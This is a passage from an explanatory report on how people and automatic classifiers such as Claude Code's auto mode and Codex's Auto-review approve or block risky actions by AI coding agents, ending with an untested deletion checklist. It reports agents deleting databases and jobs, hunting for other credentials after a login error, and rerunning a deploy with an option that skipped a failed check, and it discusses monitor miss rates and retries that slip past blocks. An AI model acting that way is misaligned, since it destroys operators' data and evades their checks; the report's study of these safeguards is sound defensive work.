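The testers had no project of their own at stake and may have wanted to finish the job. They were probably less careful than people working on their own systems, who could lose two years of customer records by approving the wrong command. But knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. The result is therefore a poor estimate of how often a database administrator would miss a command aimed at the company's live data. Even if people with something to lose caught three times as many as the testers did, they would still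 approve about 59% of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic sells the product that won the comparison, and it published the result when announcing that auto mode would become the default. The announcement doesn't list the commands used in the comparison. A classifier built to block certain kinds of destructive action will do well on clear examples of them, and less well on commands whose danger depends on the situation. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases of agents overstepping their instructions, auto mode missed 17%.

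The detection rate should be read alongside the number of harmless prompts the testers refused, which Anthropic does not report. This omission matters less here than it did for the avalanche tools, because auto mode wrongly blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in a separate test on real work.

The fall in detection from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall result. Anthropic does not state whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If the sessions had a time limit, a tester who read every prompt slowly might answer only 30, while one who clicked "approve" at once might reach 100. The group that saw the dangerous command after 50 prompts would then contain only fast clickers, who would detect it less often even if nobody's attention had declined. Anthropic could rule this out by randomly assigning each tester a position beforehand, using only positions that everyone reaches.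 It also gives no counts for the early and late groups, though the late group was probably small, because the overall rate of 13.6% is much closer to 17% than to 5%.

Familiarity is the only avalanche trap with much connection to this design, and the connection is loose. The testers had never seen the dangerous command, but they had become familiar with the box it appeared in and with clicking "approve".

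The experiment did not test the other traps. The commitment trap requires an operator who wants to reach a goal, but the testers were working on someone else's exercise. A test of social proof would need to tell the testers what other people had approved, and nobody told them. To test the expert halo, Anthropic would have had to vary how skilled the testers believed the agent was, for instance by letting half of them watch it solve a hard problem first. A vendor that can swap one prompt could easily make such changes, but no study appears to have done so.

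Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. This advice is hard to reconcile with a study in which human review caught one dangerous command in seven. It makes sense only if people review such changes differently from the testers, for example by reading one important command slowly with nothing else to do.

### What operators say about their care

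Operators describe themselves as more discriminating than the testers were. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so for unexpected requests. About a third said they had become less careful over time.

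These answers resemble those of the skiers in the avalanche vignettes, who gave great weight to the danger rating. People may sincerely intend to check deletions and still miss one that appears among dozens of similar prompts. A third of users admitted to taking less care, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that this figure understates the change.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not always review its permission requests carefully. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one of the seven types of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, which was not a reliable difference. Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed, less often approved destructive commands or changes to production settings without close review.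 Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

Developers who knew about incidents were not more cautious either. Of those aware of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those aware of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. The cause could also run the other way, since people who approve freely may run into more problems. Like McCammon's finding about trained victims, the result is a correlation and doesn't show that learning about incidents makes anyone less careful.

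The sample also calls for some caution, because Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions. They excluded the rest, mostly because people had finished the questionnaire too quickly.

### When people refuse more often

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants worked outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as answering email and booking a ride to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

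Yan compared three ways of giving permission. Some participants approved or refused each action. Others saw only the actions a model had not already approved. A third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information.

| Method | Overreach blocked | Approved the permanent deletion when asked |
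|---|---|---|
| Person decides on every action | 60% | 12 of 34 |
| Model approves some actions first | 54% | 16 of 44 |
| Person sets standing rules first | 40% | 17 of 29 |

Even the worst of these groups stopped a larger share than the testers in Anthropic's study. The experiments differ in too many ways to say why. Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, which described each action in plain language. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so refusing was a normal part of the job, whereas Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a long series of harmless ones. Yan's participants also had nothing to do but supervise. The results suggest that low detection rates are at least partly due to the conditions under which people answer.

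The standing rules protected people less than Yan had hoped, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent the decision back to a prompt. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when prompted. In 56 cases, a participant saw a prompt for something they had earlier said the assistant should never do, and in 24 of these they approved it.

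Yan can't explain why the group with rules approved more. Setting a rule may have made people feel protected, as an avalanche beacon makes skiers more willing to enter a slope, but Yan did not test this. The rule-setters saw prompts only where they had chosen "ask", so their approval rates are not strictly comparable with the other groups' rates. Yan also recruited some of the rule-setters later, without random assignment, although the main result held among those recruited at the start. People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, whether or not they had stopped much.

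### A failure restores attention briefly

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people use a coding agent on six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, which the checks did not catch. Participants knew that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

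Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers caught 57% of the defects and beginners caught 17%, though each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, as one would expect in a wicked learning environment.

Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If that difference is real, a single success was enough to undo the failure's warning effect. But the second figure comes from only six people, and overall the participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

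After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed, including defects they had missed. Detection then rose from 28% to 51%. Part of the gain may have come from practice or from knowing that the agent sometimes makes hidden errors. Still, it is what Hogarth and colleagues would predict when a wicked learning environment becomes kinder. Participants were reviewing finished code, so an operator might respond differently to a prompt that takes two seconds to answer.

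### Explanations that do not need the avalanche traps

Several older ideas could account for most of these results. One is habituation, in which a response weakens when its trigger keeps recurring without consequence. Salerno and colleagues compare clicking through prompts with learning to ignore repeated security warnings on computers. A habituated operator has hardly looked at the command, and so hasn't judged it to be safe.

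*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for habituation in the records of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. The number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in those projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

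Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also wrote fewer comments. But better code would produce the same pattern, since reviewers would have less to criticise. The agents received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of the quality of their code, so they could not tell whether approving more often was a mistake.

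Automation complacency is a related idea from research on pilots and other people who monitor machines. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, most definitions have three elements: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than they should, and misses a failure as a result. Complacency is more likely when the system is highly reliable, and it affects experts as well as novices. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. A programmer who answers prompts while thinking about the next feature divides their attention in this way. Anthropic's testers also had coding work to do, while Yan's participants only had to supervise.

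Users may also get worse at catching dangerous commands as a session goes on, even if the prompts never repeat. According to research cited in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, people get worse at spotting rare and unpredictable signals the longer they watch for them. Some users may also look closely at a command and still not realize what it would do.

| Explanation | When people should miss more | How to test it |
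|---|---|---|
| Habituation | After many prompts that look alike | Change the prompt's appearance partway through |
| Complacency | When another task competes for attention | Remove the other task |
| Declining vigilance | After a long time watching | Keep the number of prompts the same and lengthen the session |
| Unclear prompts | When the command hides its effects | Display the files or records it would delete |

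Anthropic's experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the number of prompts and the time spent rose together. The high approval rate early in a session suggests complacency, unclear prompts or indifference more than an effect that builds up over an hour's work.

McCammon's traps distort a decision that a skier usually knows they are making. All four explanations here instead describe users who may not be making a decision at all, such as someone who clicks "approve" for the sixtieth time in a morning. Warning such a user about commitment or the expert halo would probably achieve little, because those traps distort a judgment that the user may have skipped.

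The traps can have more influence when someone sets a standing permission or turns prompts off, because that is a deliberate choice. Even then, people often give simpler reasons. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues in an interview that approving each step defeats the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

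## Automatic checks in place of the permission prompt

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 for programmers who would otherwise turn permission prompts off. Its classifier now answers nearly all the requests that used to reach the operator. The operator still chooses the mode, decides which actions should prompt anyway, and can overrule a block.

### What the classifier judges

Anthropic sorts an agent's actions into three tiers, and the classifier reviews only one of them.

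| Kind of action | What happens in auto mode |
|---|---|
| Reading and searching files, and anything a narrow standing permission covers | It runs |
| Creating or editing files inside the project folder | It runs, except for a few protected files |
| Everything else, such as shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project | The classifier allows or blocks it |

Auto mode suspends standing permissions that are broad enough to let any program run, such as a rule allowing all Python commands. An operator with such a rule therefore gets more checking in auto mode than in Manual mode, where the rule still applies.

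The classifier has to judge what an action would do and whether the user authorised it. Its instructions tell it to consider a command's effects, not just its wording. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script's contents, which an ordinary prompt would not display. It treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and it treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction.

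Anthropic illustrates these rules with its internal incident log. The request to "clean up old branches", mentioned earlier, was too vague to authorise the agent's irreversible deletion. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job on a computing cluster with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. An agent that hit a login error began searching configuration files for other credentials, much as PocketOS's agent later did. When a deployment command failed a preliminary check, an agent reran it with an option that skipped the check. All four agents were trying to finish the user's task, so a person who asked only whether a command would help might well have approved it.

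The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of most commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that an agent can't cause a bad decision by, for instance, claiming that the user had already agreed. This also removes one cause of the expert halo, the fluent writing in those explanations.

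The drawback is that the classifier lacks some useful facts. If an agent restores last night's backup to a spare machine, the classifier normally gets the command but not the result, so it can't tell whether the backup works. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a remedy for one such gap. When a command could discard unsaved work in version control, Claude Code first checks whether there is any and passes the answer to the classifier.

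### Fewer needless blocks, more misses

The classifier first applies a fast filter that errs towards blocking, then a slower step that reconsiders only what the filter has flagged. Anthropic tested the March version on 10,000 actions from its employees' work and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped.

| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
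| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% |

If ten in every 10,000 actions are dangerous, the slower step would prevent about 810 needless blocks but let through about one more dangerous action. That trade-off is good if the extra action overwrites a test file, but bad if it deletes a customer database. Designers of avalanche tools face the same choice between prevention value and mobility.

The 17% is a rough estimate because it represents about nine misses in a sample of 52, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they leave out overstepping that nobody noticed. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it missed 81% of the actions that went too far, though the paper attributes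 the difference from Anthropic's figure to the different kind of work.

### Reading consent into earlier remarks

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated an earlier remark as consent. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) but had not mentioned a force-push, which overwrites the stored history. In another kind of miss, the user had approved one similar action earlier. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but found no change that did more good than harm.

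An operator in the commitment trap similarly lets an earlier agreement outweigh a visible danger. Someone who has agreed to remove some old servers may approve the deletion of a database because it seems to be part of the same decision.

The classifier's errors have a different cause from those of McCammon's committed parties, who had a goal and a reason to press on. If commitment works through effort already made, it should grow stronger as a task goes on, but in Anthropic's study of paid testers, the classifier's block rate stayed flat however long the session ran. The classifier errs by misjudging how much someone else's words cover. Operators are less likely to make that error because they know what they meant by "clean up". The paid testers did even worse than usual on the commands the classifier missed, but they had no intentions of their own to compare with the command. An operator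 who reads the command might do better on these cases.

Auto mode offers less protection when the operator's own instruction is the mistake. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, most blocks do not apply if the user's message directly and specifically describes the action. For example, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. An operator who is tired, committed to a deadline and wrong about what a database contains can therefore still order its deletion.

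Auto mode did not yet exist when Grigorev lost the course platform, but its classifier now blocks "terraform destroy" by default. Whether it would have prevented his loss depends on how he approved the command. His post says he simply let the agent go ahead, in which case the classifier would probably have stopped the command. It would probably have allowed the command if he had typed its name. A bare "yes" to the agent's proposal should not be enough under Anthropic's rules, but accepting vague approval is the classifier's most common error. The classifier also would not have had access to Terraform's list of what the command would destroy.

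### When the decision returns to the operator

After a block, the agent is instructed to find a safer way and not to work around the refusal. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and permission prompts return. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks. Auto mode resumes once the operator approves the action in the prompt.

This limit matters because repeated attempts give a dangerous action more chances to get through. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed about 43% of the time. The true figure is likely to be lower, because a classifier that blocks a command once will probably block it again in similar wording.

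Operators can also state limits in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying", and the classifier will block actions that violate them. But it reads these limits from the session's text, so they can be lost in context compaction, as Summer Yue's instruction to her email agent was. Compaction can't remove a rule in the settings file. A "deny" rule blocks an action before it reaches the classifier, and an "ask" rule written for a particular command always triggers a prompt, even in auto mode.

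### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic's evidence from real use comes from sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. On the severity scale, 0 meant a fully reversible change to a local file, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

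Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those under manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those under auto mode. The share was lower under auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so we can't tell which mode is safer without knowing what share of sessions was flagged in each. Suppose people run 100,000 sessions in each mode. If Anthropic flags 1,000 in each, 63 manual sessions and 24 auto sessions contain serious harm, and auto mode is much safer. If it flags 1,000 manual sessions but 3,000 auto sessions, the numbers are 63 and 72, and auto mode is slightly worse. Auto mode could have more flagged sessions if the safety systems also flag dangerous attempts that the classifier blocked. Anthropic does not give the flagging rates.

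The two groups may also have done different work. Auto mode was still optional, and some operators return to manual approval when they work on production systems, where severe harm is possible. That would make manual approval look worse than it is. "Manual" sessions can also include standing permissions, so some of the harmful actions may have run without anyone seeing a prompt. The comparison also excludes harm that users explicitly requested, so it provides no evidence about operators who gave a bad order themselves.

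The change of default in August made a better test possible. Individual and team plans switched to auto mode while enterprise customers stayed on manual approval for a while, so Anthropic could compare the rate of serious harm across all sessions in both groups, before and after the switch.

### From an option to the default

In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a research preview and still recommended using it in isolated environments. Auto mode became the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans on 14 August, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*. Anthropic began extending the default to new sessions in most Claude apps in late October, and by November it had made auto mode the Claude Code default on every plan. People who had chosen another mode kept it, and unattended runs still start in Manual mode.

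The advice on isolation changed over the same period. By September, Anthropic's documentation did not require isolation for auto mode and described a sandbox as an additional defence. Vaughan's account of NASA gives reason to look closely when a written standard loosens after some months without disaster. But Anthropic had tested and strengthened the classifier in the meantime, so the new advice rests on more than an absence of accidents.

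Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, and some customers do. For *Running auto mode in production* (2026), Vorwerck interviewed staff at three companies. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, leaves auto mode when a session affects production infrastructure and checks each action by hand. Kai Zhou, who works on self-driving software at Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding but reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, stops auto mode from approving messages to other people.

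These operators reserve their attention for production systems and messages, both of which can have irreversible effects. An "ask" rule for such actions produces a few prompts among long stretches of uninterrupted work, so habituation should be weaker than with a prompt every few seconds. But even rare, deliberate prompts can fail. In Yan's experiment, people who had asked to decide case by case still approved most of the harmful actions they saw.

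### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex, its coding agent, in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that Codex normally works inside a sandbox, where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands. It must request approval to act outside the sandbox. With Auto-review, a separate Codex agent answers that request instead of the operator. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays the same.

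| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or use tools that need approval |
| What the reviewer reads | User's messages, project instructions and agent's commands | User's messages, agent's visible comments, its commands and their results |
| When it stops the agent | 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, within one turn |
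| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

Codex relies more on sandbox limits than auto mode does. It can run a command that deletes files in the permitted folder without review, whereas auto mode would normally send that command to the classifier. Choosing the folder is therefore an important permission decision for a Codex operator. To reduce the number of reviews, OpenAI advises making small additions to the sandbox, such as one scratch folder, and avoiding broad rules, such as one that covers every Python command.

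The two companies also disagree about what the reviewer should read. OpenAI's reviewer sees the results of commands and can occasionally run its own read-only checks, so it could in principle find out whether a backup exists. But it also reads the agent's comments, which might influence it. When Anthropic gave its classifier both command results and the agent's comments, the classifier did worse on the overeager cases. OpenAI's reviewer might respond differently, and neither company has published a test of both designs on the same actions.

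The miss rates in the table don't resolve the question either, because synthetic cases may be easier to recognise than real ones. Anthropic's classifier missed only 5.7% of synthetic attempts to send data outside the company, though the real cases it was tested on were also of a different kind.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect on the operator with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven denials. After the other three, it stopped and asked the operator, who therefore answered three requests instead of 720.

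In a larger sample, the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests, compared with 97% for Claude Code's users. Anthropic treats the users' rate as a sign of reflexive clicking, while OpenAI presents the reviewer's rate as a sign of usability, but neither rate measures how dangerous requests were handled. The test on synthetic cases is more informative. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security.

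### Whether operators will trust the classifier too much

The people Vorwerck interviewed were already growing confident in auto mode. Kunsman said that when it stopped him, it "wasn't off base at all". His colleague Martin Emde said that seeing it block at the right time gave his team the confidence to move quickly. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they may be more satisfied than most. Both men judged the classifier by the actions it blocked, but it gives no notification when it wrongly allows a dangerous one. An operator who sees sensible blocks may also come to trust the classifier's decisions to allow actions, which would be another form of the expert halo.

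The number of blocks is also weak evidence that the classifier is useful. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May had included a block, which Vorwerck takes as a sign of its usefulness. But if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of containing a block.

False alarms could lead an operator to trust the classifier's warnings too little, even if the same operator trusts it too much when it gives no warning. If ten actions in 10,000 are dangerous, the classifier will correctly block about eight and wrongly block about 40. An operator who investigates these blocks will find that most were unnecessary, and Claude Code lets the operator retry a blocked action with manual approval by pressing a single key.

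No published study appears to have followed operators to see whether either happens. The closest evidence concerns trust in an agent's advice. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal analysis to study a data set with an AI agent and recommend a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin toss determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, against the 50% expected by chance. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

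Both options in the trial were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake. The agent also argued for its choice, whereas auto mode allows an action without comment. Still, the trial suggests that asking operators whether they defer to a classifier would be a poor way to find out.

Trusting auto mode too much would do the most damage when operators decide what an agent can reach. An operator might connect an agent to the production database because the classifier is on, much as skiers might take more risks because they carry a rescue beacon. If the classifier stops 83% of overeager actions, as in the March test, an operator who previously had no checks would cancel the benefit by exposing the database about six times as often. According to Vorwerck, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. That doesn't mean it has more access, but a company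 could check whether its own agents do by comparing the credentials they can reach before and after the switch to auto mode.

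## A go/no-go checklist for irreversible agent actions

Some operators leave auto mode when a session reaches a production system and check each action by hand. They still have to decide whether to allow a particular deletion, and the avalanche tools simplify that kind of decision. Most features of those tools have a counterpart for agents, but no published study appears to have tested an agent version on operators.

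### Which avalanche features carry over

Counting obvious signs is the method that carries over most directly to agents. An operator can check some signs without understanding the whole command, such as whether customers use the database or whether the agent picked the target itself. Software can count many of them, because session logs record which commands a check refused and account records show who created a credential. However, nobody knows how much weight each sign deserves. Bolognesi had thousands of cases to derive the NivoTest's weights from, but no comparable collection of harmful and harmless deletions exists for agents. Until one does, a plain count is easier to defend than a weighted score.

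A cut-off set in advance may work better for agents than for skiers, because a company can write it into its software, whereas skiers choose their own on the Avaluator. Any sharp cut-off will still give wrong results in some cases close to it. Floyer and Bender found that the Dangerator sometimes rated the danger too low when snowfall was just short of its 30-centimetre cut-off. Similarly, if a checklist treats a restore test as valid for seven days, the test will reassure an operator on day six even if the backup job failed on day two.

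At the planning stage, the corresponding decision is what the agent can access. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends "just-in-time" credentials for privileged actions. The operator issues these when the agent needs them, and they expire soon afterwards. If PocketOS's agent had found only expired tokens, it could not have used them to delete the volume.

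A company can also decide in advance which kinds of work an agent may do. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes how the software company Dayos did this for its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent resolves about 60% of requests, such as password resets, by itself. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and changes to permissions.

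Dayos's tiers resemble the Avaluator's terrain ratings, which stay the same from day to day. No organisation appears to publish a daily forecast of agent hazard comparable to the daily avalanche danger rating. Developers release test results with new models, but they can't know whether an operator's backups work or which passwords are stored in old files. A company could rate its own conditions each morning and raise the rating after a model update or a near miss, but nobody has shown that such a rating would predict losses.

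The Dangerator, made for places without an avalanche forecast, is a better model here. It never lets an unknown answer lower the rating, and its observations expire. Signs of slab avalanches usually count for about 48 hours and signs of a persistent weak layer for a few days, and then the user treats the answer as unknown. An operator could likewise treat it as unknown whether a backup last restored in March still works. Floyer and Bender add that users can tell from an unknown answer which information to look for.

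Skiers cross a suspect slope one at a time, so that an avalanche catches only one of them and the others can dig that person out. In the same way, an agent can delete one database and leave the next until someone has checked that nothing broke. The backups should be out of the agent's reach, unlike those at PocketOS, just as the waiting skiers should stand outside the avalanche's path. This method only helps with actions that an operator can divide. A company can send a message to 50 customers before sending it to 10,000, but it can't test the deletion of a single table by deleting half of it.

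### Making the action reversible first

Operators, unlike skiers, can often remove the hazard beforehand, so they should first ask whether the action has to be irreversible at all.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents YoloFS, a file system that makes most changes to files on the operator's machine reversible. It stages the agent's changes in a holding area and leaves the original files as they were. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and lists the files that changed, and the agent can return to an earlier snapshot if it finds a mistake. The operator then reviews the remaining changes and accepts or discards them, which the agent can't do. Reading a password can't be undone, so YoloFS can pause the agent before it opens a sensitive file and let the operator decide whether to allow it.

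Claude Code was tested on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the damage because it seemed to belong to the task. One script copied a project's source code to a release folder and then deleted the original, and the agent took this for normal behaviour. The original was still intact underneath, so an operator could have rejected the deletion.

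Deleting the wrong old database would probably look like one of those three tasks, since the operator asked for a deletion. The operator therefore still has to decide, though staging gives them more time and better information. Staging may also reduce the number of prompts. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 user decisions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and completed almost all the tasks either way. But the projects with hidden damage had at most 41 lines of code, and a program answered the prompts, so the results don't show whether people would read the final review or accept everything by reflex.

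YoloFS also covers only files, not hosted databases or emails. For a database, an operator can get a similar effect by blocking all access to it for a month and deleting it only if nothing breaks. This uses some storage and is unsuitable when a customer has a legal right to prompt erasure.

These methods matter partly because people get hundreds of approval prompts, and nobody will complete a checklist for each one. If a team's agents take 1,000 actions a day and 0.8% of those actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimates, the team has about eight a day to consider. Staging and delayed deletion would reduce that number.

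### An untested checklist

The checklist below is an untested illustration. It is for actions that would destroy or overwrite data and that the operator cannot easily stage. A sign counts as present unless someone can show that the condition beside it holds, so an unanswered question raises the count.

| Sign | Counts as present unless |
|---|---|
| Production data | No customer or colleague relies on the data |
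| No tested restore | Someone has restored this data from a backup in the past seven days, and the agent can't reach that backup |
| Inferred target | The operator named the exact target before the agent suggested one |
| Borrowed credential | The operator granted the credential for this task |
| Retry after a refusal | No person or automatic check has refused this action during the task |
| Changed model or tool | The current model and tools have already done this kind of action safely, at least on a copy |

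With no signs or one, the action may go ahead. With two or more, it may not until someone has removed enough of them.

Most deletions worth worrying about involve production data, which already counts as one sign, so in practice one more stops the action. This two-sign limit is strict. If each of the other five signs were independently present in 20% of safe production deletions, the limit would stop 67% of those deletions (1 − 0.8⁵). Raising the limit to three signs would reduce this to 26%, but would also let an agent delete a live database whose backup nobody has tested.

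The strict limit is easier to accept because an operator can remove most of the signs, for instance by testing a backup, issuing a narrower credential or rehearsing the deletion on a copy. A no-go then often means a delay of half an hour. A successful restore test also reduces the potential harm, since a mistaken deletion would then cause an outage and lose the most recent changes, but not the whole database.

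Judging from the published accounts, the deletions that Lemkin, Yue, Grigorev and Crane suffered all had at least two of the checklist's signs. This is weak evidence for the checklist, because its signs come largely from incidents like theirs. Three of the four operators never saw a request to delete anything, so a paper checklist would not have helped them. The software would have had to block the action until someone completed the checklist.

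Enforcement also matters because an operator who ignores a warning saves time and, unlike a skier, is in no physical danger. A company should therefore have someone other than the operator control the limit. A person working alone could delay any increase in the limit until the next day, after the pressure to finish has passed.

Checklist answers should come from records where possible. Floyer and Bender found that the Dangerator sometimes underestimated avalanche danger because amateurs reported no slab avalanches or persistent weak layers where professionals had found them. An operator who answers from memory that the backups work may be wrong in the same way, but can check the log for the date of the last restore.

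### Two requests to delete an old database

Suppose an online shop has moved to a new ordering system, but two older databases, "orders_old" and "orders_2019", remain on its live server. On Monday, the operator tells an agent to "clean up the old database". The agent proposes deleting orders_old because of its name. Nobody has noticed that the shop's refunds page still reads from that database.

The checklist gives a clear no-go. On Tuesday, the operator tries again after an hour's preparation, this time asking the agent to delete orders_2019.

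| Sign | Monday: "clean up the old database" | Tuesday: "delete orders_2019" |
|---|---|---|
| Production data | Present: nobody has checked who uses it | Present: the accountant may still need it |
| No tested restore | Present: backups run nightly, but nobody has restored one | Absent: the operator restored a copy this morning and the row counts matched |
| Inferred target | Present: the agent chose by name | Absent: the operator named it |
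| Borrowed credential | Present: the agent found an administrator's password in a settings file | Absent: the new credential works on this database only and expires in an hour |
| Retry after a refusal | Absent | Absent |
| Changed model or tool | Absent | Absent |
| Result | 4 signs: no-go | 1 sign: go |

On Monday, the operator didn't need to know about the refunds page to get the right answer. The signs showed only that nobody had established what the database was for or whether it could be restored. On Tuesday, the narrow credential would have protected orders_old even if the agent had misread the request.

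A mistaken action can also pass the checklist. If the accountant needs orders_2019 for a tax audit, Tuesday's deletion was wrong, and it passed because the operator had confidently named the target. The shop can recover the data from the restored copy if the operator keeps it. Blocking access to the database for a month first would have been safer, since the accountant would probably have complained before anything was lost.

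### What existing rules would decide

The best-known published rule for limiting agents is probably Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). It leads to a different answer from the official guidance, and both treat Monday's request and Tuesday's the same way.

| Rule | Monday's request | Tuesday's request |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative checklist | No-go | Go |
| Meta | No approval needed, unless the agent reads untrusted text | The same |
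| IMDA | A person must approve | A person must approve |
| Australian Cyber Security Centre | A person must approve, if an agent does this work at all | The same |

Meta's rule defends against prompt injection by allowing an unsupervised agent at most two of three properties in a session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. The reasoning is that an attacker needs all three, because the planted text has to reach the agent, and the agent then has to reach something valuable and act. If the agent needs all three, a person or another reliable check must approve what it does.

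The shop's agent can access a live system and change it, so it has two of the three properties that Meta's rule counts. If it reads only what the shop's staff have written, the rule would let it delete either database without asking anyone. Meta gives a similar example of an internal coding agent that changes production systems with few human interventions, protected by a filter on whose writing it may read. If the shop's agent also reads the orders, the rule would no longer let it delete a database without asking, because customers may have typed anything into the delivery notes.

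Meta warns that the rule does not cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a person may confirm a warning blindly. The rule therefore doesn't conflict with the checklist. But an operator who took it for a general safety rule would see nothing wrong with Monday's request, because no attacker is involved.

Singapore's framework covers mistakes as well as attacks. The first version of the framework appeared in January 2026, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a press release from MDDI, the country's digital ministry. The current version dates from May and was updated in June. IMDA advises organisations to require human approval for irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data. It prefers that software enforce this, because an agent may ignore or forget an instruction. If nobody is available to approve the action,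 the software should refuse it.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also want human approval before an agent deletes critical records. They say designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The same guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, the shop shouldn't let an agent perform either deletion. But the advice on approving deletions suggests that the agencies expect some organisations to let agents delete critical records anyway.

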